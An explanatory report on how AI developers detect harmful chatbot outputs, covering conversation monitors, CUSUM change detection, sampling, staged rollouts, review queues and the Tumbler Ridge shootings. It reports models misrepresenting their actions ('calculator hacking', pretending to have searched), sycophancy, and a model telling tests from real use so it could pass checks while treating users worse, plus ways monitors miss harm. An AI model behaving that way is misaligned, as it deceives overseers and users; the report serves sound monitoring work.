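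Nearly nine in ten of the conversations that triggered an alert went on to fail, mainly because most conversations in the test failed. If only 1% of conversations went wrong, the same rates would produce about 25 false alerts for every correct one. A developer could use such a weak signal to make the chatbot more cautious, but not to send every alert to a reviewer. The test also stopped at eight turns, used conversations that had already finished, and counted wrong answers instead of harmful ones.

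The survival study also gives a reason not to simply add up evidence over a conversation. Sudden changes from one user message to the next greatly increased the risk of failure, but more total change over the conversation reduced it. Li, Krishnan and Padman suggest that models adapt to gradual changes in a conversation. However, the paper also reports that the conversations with the most total change failed soonest, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

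Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, simulated thousands of attempts to obtain forbidden material from AI models and tested whether a classifier could predict from the early turns which attempts would succeed. The classifier measured how the wording changed from message to message, without judging whether any message was forbidden. The researchers compared conversations of equal length, because length alone had almost perfectly revealed which attempts succeeded.

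The classifier had an AUROC of 0.70 when given six turns and 0.61, slightly better than chance (0.5), when given only the first two. Llama Guard, which detects harmful content, fell to 0.49 when Ozmen and Majumdar withheld the last two turns. This is unsurprising because the openly harmful material tends to come at the end and Llama Guard isn't designed to predict it. Every conversation in the test was an attempt at misuse, so the experiment can't show how often the classifier would flag an ordinary user.

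Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, found no reliable warning. He gave three models 100-turn conversations that required them to track something that kept changing, such as the stock in several warehouses. The models' accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even when the questions got no harder.

A monitor in real use wouldn't know the correct answers, so Şenol tested signals that don't require them. As GPT-4o-mini's accuracy collapsed, its separately generated answers to the same question became slightly more alike in wording. The logical coherence of its reasoning fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. Its answers also agreed with one another less often, but this decline was slow and came long after most of the accuracy had gone. A model that has the wrong stock figure can still reason from it consistently, so a monitor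 that looks for confusion detects little.

The decline also began at the first turn, so the monitors had no period of normal behaviour for comparison. Şenol therefore ran another test in which the models received a correct summary of the current stock instead of the whole conversation. Accuracy then stayed high except when he deliberately made the questions harder. At a threshold chosen to limit false alarms, a CUSUM monitor that tracked whether each answer was right detected 6 of 18 such changes in one model and 1 of 18 in another. A monitor based on coherence signalled in 11 and 16 of the 18 conversations with a change, but also in 6 and 3 of the 12 without one.

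Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains so little data. Şenol calculates the smallest drop in accuracy that a monitor can reliably detect from the last n answers. With a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection, it is

(1.64 × s₀ + 0.84 × s₁) ÷ √n,

where s₀ and s₁ measure how much single answers vary before and after the drop. For a model that starts at 80% accuracy and a monitor that looks at 20 answers, the result is 24 percentage points. Checking again after every turn needs a stricter threshold, which raises it to about 38 points. Pooling 18 conversations reduces the 24 points to five. That would help with a fault that affects many users at once, but a developer can't pool one user's delusion with other people's conversations.

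The survival monitor may have succeeded where Şenol's monitors failed because its task was much easier. Li, Krishnan and Padman trained it on conversations with labelled failures and the same kinds of pressure as the test, and it could check the user's messages for the pressure that caused those failures. Şenol's monitors looked for a decline in reply quality that had no such visible cause. Neither experiment included users who slowly draw a chatbot into a delusion, but Şenol's result is probably the better guide to that kind of harm, because such users don't follow a fixed list of challenges and each reply may be fluent and consistent with the last.

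### Dating harm that has no first bad reply

With a running total of evidence, there are two ways to date the first occurrence. In the worked example, the pattern begins at turn one and the total reaches 3 at turn six. If staff recognise the harm at turn ten, detection latency is nine turns measured from the start of the pattern, or four measured from turn six.

First occurrence should not be defined as the turn on which the monitor's total reaches its threshold. The alarm sounds on that same turn, so the measured signal delay would always be zero, however slow the monitor was. Raising the threshold would make the alarm sound later, but the reported delay would still be zero.

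Reviewers can date the first occurrence without relying on the monitor. The developer can cut the conversation off at different turns and ask people who haven't seen the rest whether it already breaks the written rule. First occurrence is the earliest cut at which most of them agree that it does. The developer can search a 200-turn conversation with about eight cuts by starting in the middle and halving the remaining range each time. Each cut needs new reviewers, because anyone who has read as far as turn 100 can't judge turn 50 without hindsight. The search works only if a conversation stays harmful once it becomes harmful. This is a lot of work, but a developer needs to do it only for serious incidents and for a sample of conversations used to test its monitors.

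The running total is still useful for finding where to look. If the total can't fall below zero, the turn after it was last zero is a reasonable estimate of where the pattern began. For the user with 100 harmless turns, that is turn 101. An incident timeline can list this turn as the start of the pattern and the reviewers' date as the first occurrence, just as it can list a faulty update's release date separately from the first dangerous answer.

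The published accounts of Brooks's case do not identify the turn at which ChatGPT's encouragement became harmful. His delusion lasted roughly three weeks, but that figure cannot be used as a measured detection latency.

### Notes carried from one conversation to the next

If a total resets with each new chat, the system will miss a pattern spread over several. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes a model, trained for safety reasoning, that writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier remarks that might matter in a rare, high-risk situation. ChatGPT can use a note in a later conversation to recognise that a seemingly ordinary request is dangerous, and then withhold details, try to calm the user or suggest a safer alternative. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised OpenAI on when to create a note and how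 long ChatGPT should use it.

OpenAI tested ChatGPT's replies in conversations written to resemble high-risk situations. The table shows how much its rate of safe replies improved.

| | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerges within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Risk emerges across several conversations | 39% | 52% |

The figures for several conversations are for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. The gains within one conversation come from training ChatGPT to make better use of earlier turns, so they don't measure the effect of the notes.

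OpenAI doesn't give the rates before and after the change, so the size of the gains is hard to judge. A 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% safe replies to 30%, or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also designed and ran the tests itself and chose difficult cases, so the gains in real conversations may be quite different.

The results also don't show how quickly OpenAI learns of a dangerous conversation. A safer reply can prevent harm without any staff member knowing about the conversation, and the announcement gives no detection times and doesn't mention alerts to reviewers. If the notes work as intended, they should reduce the number of harmful outputs, but the remaining ones could take just as long to detect as before.

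The notes also cover only suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A conversation like Brooks's, with grandiose beliefs but no threat to anyone, might not produce a note. OpenAI says it may extend the method to areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

An error in a note could persist for as long as OpenAI keeps the note. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI considers them generally accurate, but the averages don't show how many notes contained a serious mistake, such as attributing a fictional character's plan to the user writing the novel. Şenol's summaries were always correct because a program calculated them, and Şenol expects summaries written by a model to work less well.

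### The privacy of retained context

A developer that keeps more of users' conversations can detect more harm, but people tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else. A record of a user's crises could leak, or a court could demand it. Users who know that the chatbot may retain a remark about suicide for later conversations might not mention suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot would then lose the chance to help. A mistaken record can also do harm, particularly where an alert could lead to a ban or a report to the police.

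OpenAI says that it restricts the notes to facts relevant to safety, that it keeps them for a limited time, and that ChatGPT uses them only for a serious safety concern, never for general personalisation. In its internal tests, users had no meaningful preference between everyday replies written with and without the notes.

A short note exposes less than a long transcript, but it may preserve the transcript's most sensitive sentence, so its length isn't a good measure of its privacy. The time limit on keeping notes protects privacy but also limits detection. A developer that deleted its notes after 30 days would miss a connection between two warning signs six weeks apart. OpenAI hasn't published its limit, so outsiders can't judge whether it balances privacy and detection sensibly.

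Akpinar and colleagues would keep less information about the user. Their monitor scores only the chatbot's replies, although a reply often repeats what the user has just said and so can still reveal private information. They recommend encrypting the monitor's results, restricting access to them and deleting them when they are no longer needed. They also suggest testing monitors on artificial or previously published conversations, so that staff don't routinely have to read private ones.

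They also warn developers not to use the flags to judge particular users or conversations, since a flag isn't evidence that anyone has been harmed. A developer that followed this advice could use the flags to learn that a new model encourages attachment too often and retrain it, but not to find another user like Allan Brooks while he was still talking to the chatbot. Someone would have to look at that user's conversation. OpenAI permits this for flagged activity, though its reviewers have only limited access to the user's data.

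## Detecting a change in the outputs of a whole service

Even a developer that never uses a flag to judge one user can count flags across millions of conversations and notice when a rare harmful output becomes more frequent. Running a large model over every conversation is expensive, so the developer may check only a random sample. The average wait for the first catch is then

expected days = 1 ÷ (outputs per day × harmful share × share sampled × recall).

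Suppose a chatbot produces 1,000,000 outputs a day and one in 100,000 is harmful, or ten a day. A 1% sample includes a harmful output every ten days on average, so a monitor with 50% recall takes 20 days on average to detect one. By then the chatbot has produced about 200 harmful outputs.

The figure of 200 harmful outputs depends only on the share of outputs sampled and the recall. A service ten times as large would catch its first one in two days, but still after about 200 harmful outputs. The wait at the smaller service also varies a lot. It would be under 14 days half the time, and 60 days or more one time in 20.

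The sample contains 10,000 outputs a day, so even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, reviewers would dismiss about 200 false alerts before seeing a real one.

Checking 10% of outputs would cut the wait to two days but require ten times as many checks. The developer could instead keep the sample small and target it at conversations more likely to be harmful. OpenAI describes a method called LASER, which uses small classifiers to find the conversations most worth checking with a reasoning model. If the chosen 1% contained 30% of the harmful outputs (an invented figure), the first catch would take about 16 hours. However, classifiers trained on known harms may miss a new one. To estimate how common the harm is from a targeted sample, the developer must also give less weight to catches from the kinds of conversations it checks more often. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest a correction of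 this kind for estimating very rare failures in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*.

### Adding up the daily counts

Catching a harmful output for the first time shows that such outputs occur, but not that they have become more common. If the service has always produced ten a day, the developer should still expect to catch one every 20 days. Detecting a rise is a problem in quickest change detection, the branch of statistics concerned with detecting changes as fast as possible while limiting false alarms.

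Early factory inspectors compared each new measurement with fixed limits and ignored the earlier ones. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012), this works for large faults but can be very slow to detect small ones. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the evidence with CUSUM, the running total that can't fall below zero. The developer can apply CUSUM to a whole service by adding one score a day instead of one per turn.

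If catches are independent, the score is

(today's catches × ln(c ÷ b)) − (c − b),

where b is the normal average number of catches a day and c is the average after the rise the developer wants to detect.

Suppose the developer in the example samples 5% of outputs, so that it normally catches one harmful output every four days (b = 0.25), and wants to know if the rate doubles (c = 0.5). Each catch adds 0.69 to the total and each day subtracts 0.25. Two catches in one day raise the total from zero to 1.14, and four days without a catch then lower it to 0.14. While the rate is normal, the average daily score is slightly negative, so the total keeps returning to zero. After the rate doubles, the average daily score is about +0.1 and the total starts to climb.

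The developer raises an alarm when the total reaches a chosen level. A false alarm here means an alarm about the service when nothing has changed, so the useful measure is the average time between false alarms, not the share of harmless replies flagged. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that setting the level to the natural logarithm of the desired time between false alarms keeps them at least that far apart on average. For one false alarm every 365 days, the level is ln 365, or 5.9.

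### The cost of fewer false alarms

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, worked out how good such a rule can be. No method is fastest for every possible date of the change, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work, explains. Lorden therefore judged each method by its average delay in the worst case. For CUSUM, that is a change that comes when the total is at zero, because any total above zero is a head start. He showed that, when false alarms are rare, the shortest achievable delay is roughly

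ln(time between false alarms) ÷ information per observation,

and that CUSUM achieves it. The information is the average score after the change. Later work proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by Lorden's standard.

In the example, each day supplies about 0.1 units of information. Allowing one false alarm a year means a delay of about 59 days (5.9 ÷ 0.1), and allowing one a month reduces it to about 34. The difference is modest because, as *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) explains, the time between false alarms grows exponentially with the alarm level, while the delay grows only in proportion to it. Raising the level by one unit makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer and adds ten days. Still, at the doubled rate of 20 harmful outputs a day, the 25 extra days mean 500 more harmful outputs.

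The size of the rise affects detection time far more than the choice of alarm level does. The table uses the same service and one false alarm a year, with the score set for the rise in each row.

| Rise in the harmful share | Information per day | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0012 | 13 years |
| 50% | 0.027 | 218 days |
| Twofold | 0.097 | 61 days |
| Fivefold | 1.0 | 6 days |
| Tenfold | 3.5 | 2 days |

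The delay for a twofold rise is 61 days instead of 59 because the information is slightly under 0.1. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also states that delay is inversely proportional to information in financial data, so faint changes take a long time to find. For small rises, halving the size of the rise roughly quadruples the delay.

The earlier calculation for user complaints worked only if the developer knew when to start counting. CUSUM also removes that requirement. With 200 unrelated complaints a day and eight extra ones, each day supplies about 0.16 units of information. CUSUM would take about 37 days to detect the change, compared with 28 for a developer that knew the starting date.

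These delays are approximations. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated a related method and found that a refined version of the formula overestimated the delay by about half when false alarms were common, but by only 9% when they were extremely rare.

### Why chatbot traffic breaks the assumptions

The simple formula makes two assumptions that are not quite true of a chatbot: that the developer knows how the counts behave before and after the change, and that each observation is independent of the others.

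Nobody knows in advance how large a rise will be. If the developer sets the score for a doubling and the rate rises tenfold, the alarm takes about four days, instead of the two it would take with a score set for a tenfold rise. But if the rise is less than 44%, the average score stays negative and the total keeps falling back to zero, so an alarm could take years. Lorden also studied a rule that uses whichever size of rise, within a range, best fits the data. As false alarms become rare, its delay approaches what the developer could achieve by knowing the size of the rise in advance. This rule takes more computation because the developer has to go back over past counts instead of just updating one total.

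Observations aren't independent, because users react to what they have already read. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues for change detection in deployed language models, but points out that their prompts depend on earlier replies, that the sources they search keep changing, and that tools feed results back into the conversation. One person with a script that repeats a working jailbreak could add nine catches in a day, enough to take the total from zero past 5.9 and raise a false alarm when the service hasn't changed. Counting each account once would prevent that false alarm. Versions of CUSUM for dependent data have much the same formula for the delay, but they need a model of how each observation depends on the ones before it.

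The rate before a change also varies. Williams and colleagues applied the same automated graders to OpenAI's traffic over several months and found that the rate of a given misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between that model and the next. Changes to the system prompt may account for some of this. A developer that treated the first week's rate as normal could get a false alarm when the start of the school term changes how people use the service.

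False alarms accumulate over daily checks, as they do over the turns of a conversation. A daily test at the usual 5% level will raise about 18 a year when nothing has changed. *Who Drifted* (2026) measured this effect for what it calls the industry default, a rolling z-test that compares recent results with the normal average. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in the other. A carefully calibrated method related to CUSUM kept false alarms under control but missed a subtle real change. The paper's own method, which remains valid however often the developer checks, detected every change that was detectable with its budget of test examples.

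The changes in that experiment were in the grader. Developers often use a language model to decide which outputs are harmful, and if that model becomes more lenient, the measured rate of harmful outputs falls while users get the same replies as before. Developers can guard against this by regularly giving the grader examples whose correct marks are known.

Real monitors can fall far short of the theory even where it fits fairly well. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) applied Lorden's formula to detecting the token in a single reply at which a model starts to make things up. With an average of one false alarm per 100 tokens, the estimated lower limit on the delay was 1.3 tokens. A neural network that worked like CUSUM took 11 to 13 tokens to detect the onsets it caught, but it caught fewer than a third, and counting the misses raised the delay to between 56 and 66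 tokens. Itkin, an independent researcher, attributes much of the gap to the network's score, which used less than a quarter of the available information. A developer whose daily score used the same share of the available information would wait about 266 days for the alarm instead of 59.

Most developers would also want to watch for more than one kind of harm. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) surveys methods for this. The simplest is to run a separate total for each category, but then the false alarms add up. To keep to one false alarm a year across 20 categories, the developer must allow each category only one in 20 years. At 0.1 units a day, that raises the delay from 59 days to 89.

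### Releasing to a few users first

A developer has little control over its traffic, but it can choose how many people get a new model while it waits for evidence. Suppose an update makes harmful outputs ten times as common, so that one in 10,000 is harmful. The developer can check 10,000 outputs a day and detects half of the harmful ones among them. It could release the update to everyone and check 1% of outputs, or release it to 1% of users and check everything they receive.

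| | Everyone at once, 1% checked | 1% of users, all checked |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs checked a day | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average catches a day | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delay, with one false alarm a year | 8 days | 8 days |
| Harmful outputs from the update by then | About 840 | About 8 |

The small release is no faster, but exposure is a hundred times lower.

A small first rollout works only if the developer waits long enough. At an average of one detection every two days, a two-day trial has a 37% chance of detecting nothing, and the developer needs six days for a 95% chance of at least one detection. If the update introduced a new harm in only one output per 100,000, reaching that 95% chance would take 60 days. Few companies would hold back a release for two months, so a small first rollout mostly protects against fairly common faults.

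After the Claude Code faults of spring 2026, Anthropic promised "soak periods" (fixed waits before a change goes further), gradual rollouts and a broader set of tests for any change that might make the model less capable. Anthropic didn't say how long the soak periods would last, so it is hard to judge which faults they could catch. Its small trial groups had missed the routing fault of 2025.

The first group can also be the developer's own staff. OpenAI deployed a new model designed for long tasks to a limited group internally, and paused the deployment after a series of incidents. It then turned the failures into tests, and says that improving the model's results on them led to safer behaviour in production. Deploying to staff first probably works better for agents than for chatbots, because engineers will give an agent many long and difficult jobs but are unlikely to ask a chatbot the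 things a lonely teenager would.

### Comparing each release with the last

A staged rollout also lets the developer compare the old and new versions fairly over the same period. If the developer assigned people to the versions at random, a school holiday or a news story should affect both groups alike. Comparing this month's rate with last month's makes it hard to separate the effect of the update from the effects of everything else that changed.

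Williams and colleagues compared misbehaviour by new models before and after release. Before release, they took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and the same grader counted them in real traffic after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

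When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the forecasts got the direction right 84% of the time. The forecast rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones. But for GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous model was nearly as good, and gave the better forecast for nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. Counting cases after release avoids this problem because it uses outputs from the real service. At the actual rate, one day's sample of 10,000 outputs would contain three or four cases.

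The count excluded business customers, developers using the API, temporary chats and anyone who had opted out of letting OpenAI use their data. A harm confined to the excluded traffic could have become a hundred times more common without affecting the results. A comparison can also miss harms it doesn't measure, as happened when OpenAI's A/B test favoured the sycophantic update.

### Running the same test prompts all day

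Harmful outputs are so rare in natural traffic that the developer spends most of its effort checking harmless ones. Test prompts designed to provoke failures are much more informative. If a model fails 2% of 1,000 such prompts and an update raises that to 3%, running the set daily provides about 2.2 units of information a day. The developer can then detect the change in under three days, with the same false alarm rate of one a year. Detecting the same proportional rise, 50%, took 218 days in natural traffic.

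*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap test that sends a short fixed prompt, asks for a single token in reply and records the probability the model gave each possible token. If those probabilities shift by much more than usual, something about the model has probably changed. The researchers checked 189 services from ten providers every hour for more than four months, and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive. They had no official record of changes to compare with, so they counted a change only when a result was at least 12 standard deviations above its running average. The test would cost $0.14 a year, against $146 and $332 for two alternatives, and was the most accurate of the three.

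*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for an ordinary customer, who doesn't know the model's internal settings and wants to spend as little as possible on queries.

A test like this can't show whether a change is harmful. Developers would find it most useful for catching unintended changes, such as requests going to the wrong servers. But a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect only one hourly check in 125, or about one every five days. Testing each group of servers separately would work better.

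Anthropic promised in September 2025 to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the misrouting. It also added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Six months later Claude Code began to get worse, and Anthropic's evaluations didn't at first reproduce the problems users described. The faults were in Claude Code's own software and settings, and the company quickly confirmed that the underlying service was working normally. Tests run directly on the model can miss faults in the product around it. Neither of Anthropic's two accounts describes a continuous production test raising the first alarm, so they don't show how quickly such tests work.

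A model may also behave better when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts as tests or real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts in each group of standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. A model that can tell the difference could keep passing the same daily prompts while its behaviour towards users got worse. Prompts taken from real conversations should reduce this risk, since GPT-5.2 labelled only about 5% of the conversations simulated from such prompts as tests.

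### Finding a harm that nobody has defined

This counting requires a definition of the harmful output. To detect a new kind of harm, the developer needs a way to notice unfamiliar patterns.

Williams and colleagues ran an automated audit that looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in their simulated conversations. It would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to do it. This is encouraging, but they ran the audit in hindsight, so it doesn't provide a real detection time. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, whereas a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

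Clustering can find new patterns while exposing less of what people write. A language model summarises each conversation without names or other identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Staff then read a description of each group instead of the conversations. A group that is new or has suddenly grown is worth investigating. Anthropic analyses summaries in a broadly similar way to find influence operations.

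To protect privacy, a developer could hide any group with too few conversations, since a description of three people's messages might identify them. This rule delays detection. Suppose a new harm appears in ten conversations a day and staff can see only groups of 50 or more. The group becomes visible after five days if the system summarises every conversation, but after 500 days if it summarises a 1% sample.

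## Human review and action after an alert

A monitor can raise an alert within a second, but the developer may still take days to act on it. In the earlier medicine example, the classifier flagged the dangerous dose after one minute, but the alert sat in a queue for more than two days.

An alert normally joins a queue, where a person or a program decides how urgent it is (triage). An investigator then reads the conversation and any related activity, and someone decides what to do. The developer may block replies, ban the user, roll back a faulty update, or contact the user's family or the police. Queueing, triage and investigation add to the recognition delay, and the decision and action add to the response time.

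At OpenAI, reviewers refer cases that may involve serious real-world harm for a more thorough investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk. Only a limited number of cases reach this stage. OpenAI's description of the process doesn't include how long any of these steps takes.

### How a queue grows

Suppose a developer's monitors raise 1,000 alerts a day and its reviewers can handle 900. The queue grows by 100 a day, so 6,000 alerts are waiting after 60 days. If the reviewers take them in order, a new alert waits 6,000 ÷ 900 = 6.7 days. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of reviewers.

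| Alerts reviewed a day | Alerts waiting after 60 days | Wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| 990 | 600 | 15 hours |
| 900 | 6,000 | 6.7 days |
| 800 | 12,000 | 15 days |
| 500 | 30,000 | 60 days |

With 900 reviews a day, the wait grows by about 2.7 hours every day and would take more than two years to reach three months. With 500 reviews a day, it would reach three months in 90 days. Unless alerts have surged suddenly, a developer whose alerts wait for months has either tolerated a small shortage of reviewers for years or has far too few of them.

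A week's delay before review is harmless for some alerts and disastrous for others. If a user writes on 1 March that he will attack someone on 5 March, and the monitor flags the message the same day, a reviewer who opens the alert 6.7 days later will see it two days after the attack.

Hiring enough people to review 1,000 alerts a day would stop the queue from growing, but a new alert would still wait six days. At 1,100 a day, the team would clear the backlog in 60 days. Reducing false alarms can clear it faster. A cut of 48%, like the one Business Standard reported for OpenAI's child abuse image classifier, would leave 520 alerts a day, and the original team could clear the backlog in 16 days.

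Queues also form in teams that have enough capacity on average, because cases arrive in bunches and some take much longer than others. This matters most for the few specialists who investigate threats of violence. For one specialist, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average wait = average time per case × u ÷ (1 − u),

where u is the share of the specialist's time spent on cases. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and vary widely in length. If a case takes a day on average, the wait is one day for a specialist who is busy half the time, nine days at 90% and 19 days at 95%. Two specialists who share one list and are each busy 90% of the time cut the nine days to just over four. A manager who keeps investigators fully occupied may think the team is efficient, but urgent cases pay for it.

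User complaints can stall in the same way. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested OpenAI's reporting form for users in the European Union and got a response to only one of its 20 reports, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. Someone at OpenAI may have read the others without replying, but the person who complained cannot tell.

### Sorting alerts by urgency

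Triage can speed up review of urgent alerts with little delay to the rest. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 daily alerts are urgent, and reviewers always take them first and finish them the same day. That leaves 850 reviews a day for the other 950 alerts. After 60 days, a new non-urgent alert waits 7.1 days, compared with 6.7 without triage.

Triage can delay urgent alerts by ranking them too low. If it misses one in ten, five urgent alerts a day join the slow queue and wait slightly longer than they would have without sorting. These are likely to be the less obvious cases. Shouted threats about a boss are easy to rank highly, but the man in the earlier example, who calmly asks when the office car park empties, may rank near the bottom unless the program also reads his angry messages from the hour before.

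Ranking every alert by score is even riskier. If reviewers always open the highest-scoring alerts first and can handle 900 of each day's 1,000, they never reach the lowest 100. After 60 days, 6,000 alerts remain unopened, some of them two months old. Yet the average recorded wait is under a day, because it includes only the alerts that reviewers opened.

A developer can limit this risk by reserving some reviews, say 50 a day, for alerts chosen at random from the low-priority backlog. This also measures how often triage is wrong. If the first 1,000 alerts sampled, which take 20 days to review, include two urgent cases, the backlog of 6,000 probably contains about a dozen. The developer can also raise an alert's priority as it ages, score it again when the user sends new messages, and have any case with a stated date reviewed before that date.

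### Acting before a reviewer has read the case

Some actions don't have to wait for human review. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company automatically blocks replies that its classifiers find contrary to the model's safety training, with stronger protections for minors and logged-out users. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will also be able to automatically end chats that show signs of someone fixating on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. When its systems flag an attempt to get child abuse material, ChatGPT removes the conversation and suspends the user for 24 hours.

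The table compares OpenAI's possible actions.

| Action | Who or what decides | Can OpenAI undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Block a reply | Classifier | Yes |
| End a chat | Automatic system | Mostly, since the user can start another |
| Suspend a user for 24 hours | Automatic system | Yes |
| Ban a user | Reviewers | Yes, on appeal |
| Alert a parent to acute distress | Automatic system and reviewers | No |
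| Notify the police | Investigators, with expert advice in difficult cases | No |

It makes sense to require less evidence for actions that are easy to undo. A mistaken 24-hour suspension is annoying but does less harm than a mistaken call to the police, which can't be taken back. Quick, reversible actions also give a reviewer time to examine the case, provided the queue is short. If the wait is 6.7 days, a 24-hour suspension ends days before the review starts.

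When an update is faulty, the developer has to act on the system rather than on a user, and this can be slow. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took 24 hours.

### Alerts to parents

Parents who link their OpenAI account to a teenager's can't read the teenager's conversations, but OpenAI may notify them when its systems and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. It shares only the information parents need to support the teenager. Since July 2026, according to Constantin, OpenAI has also alerted linked parents when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI said in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who could receive similar notices.

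Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that studies technology and children, tested the alerts in 2026. Its researchers spent up to an hour discussing suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on new accounts linked to parents. None of these conversations produced an alert, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new teen safety features have been branded an 'unacceptable risk'*, though the researchers eventually got alerts on older accounts with weeks of relevant history.

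OpenAI disputes the findings, saying in WHYY's *Report says new ChatGPT teen mode poses ‘unacceptable risk’ to youth safety* that the tests don't accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. A critical press release, Safe on Social's *What ChatGPT for Teens Should Teach Us This Digital Citizenship Week* (2026), reports that OpenAI also said much of the testing took place before the parental controls were fully active and that alerts take about three hours to switch on.

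Those three hours are set-up time, so they don't show how long a reviewer takes to decide whether to contact a parent, but they could still explain the result. If the researchers began talking as soon as they had linked the accounts, even a perfect monitor would have sent no alert, and a real family would have this gap only once. But if the system needs weeks of history before it reacts, it would miss a teenager whose crisis begins suddenly. In a better test, researchers would link the accounts, wait a day before the first conversation, and then check for alerts for several days, since an alert still waiting for review looks the same as no alert.

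### The Tumbler Ridge shootings

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then six people at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account about eight months earlier.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who considered both whether it had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't refer it to the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which OpenAI's threshold required.

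About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the case at the time, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. People affected by the shootings have since sued, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). OpenAI denies the claims.

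According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which also draws on the Journal, Van Rootselaar described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June, and OpenAI banned the account the same month, so detection took a few weeks at most. A faster classifier would have changed little, because the reviewers already had the conversations and the case fell below the threshold for referral.

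That threshold depended heavily on the word "imminent". The attack came nearly eight months after the ban, so the reviewers may have been right that it wasn't imminent in June. A rule that requires imminence will exclude people who are dangerous but not yet ready to act, though an early alert about them would give the police the most time to help or stop them.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar used a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for finding banned users who return, but it discovered this account only after the authorities had released her name, and then gave it to the police. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026), which relies on her chat history and unnamed sources, reports repeated conversations about building and using firearms between June 2025 and February 2026, including in September.

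The September conversations presumably took place on the second account, since OpenAI had closed the first. If ChatGPT's replies in them broke OpenAI's rules, the detection latency was at least four months, and the replies were found only because of the attack. The ban failed to stop the user, and no monitor is known to have caught the second set of conversations. A timeline of the first account alone would miss this and show only prompt detection followed by containment.

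OpenAI has since changed its criteria for referrals. O'Leary wrote that the company had refined them "several months ago" with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. The new criteria allow for a user who may be about to commit violence but hasn't told ChatGPT the target, means and timing. She said OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 if it discovered that account under the new criteria.

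The phrase "several months ago" suggests that the criteria changed before the attack. If so, reviewers might have referred this case to the police in time by rechecking those they had closed under the old criteria. O'Leary doesn't say exactly when the change took effect or whether anyone rechecked old cases. Any developer that lowers its threshold should recheck closed cases, because someone whom reviewers judged harmless under the old criteria may still be planning an attack.

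In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company hadn't alerted the authorities, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026). Nobody can know whether an alert would have prevented the shootings. The police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns.

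### When to tell the police

Tim Marple, who used to work on OpenAI's investigations team, thinks the police should judge whether a threat is credible. In comments to the New York Times that SFist reported, he suggested that AI companies file suspicious activity reports with federal investigators, as banks do. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, compared the companies to therapists, who have a duty to warn people if they know someone will get hurt.

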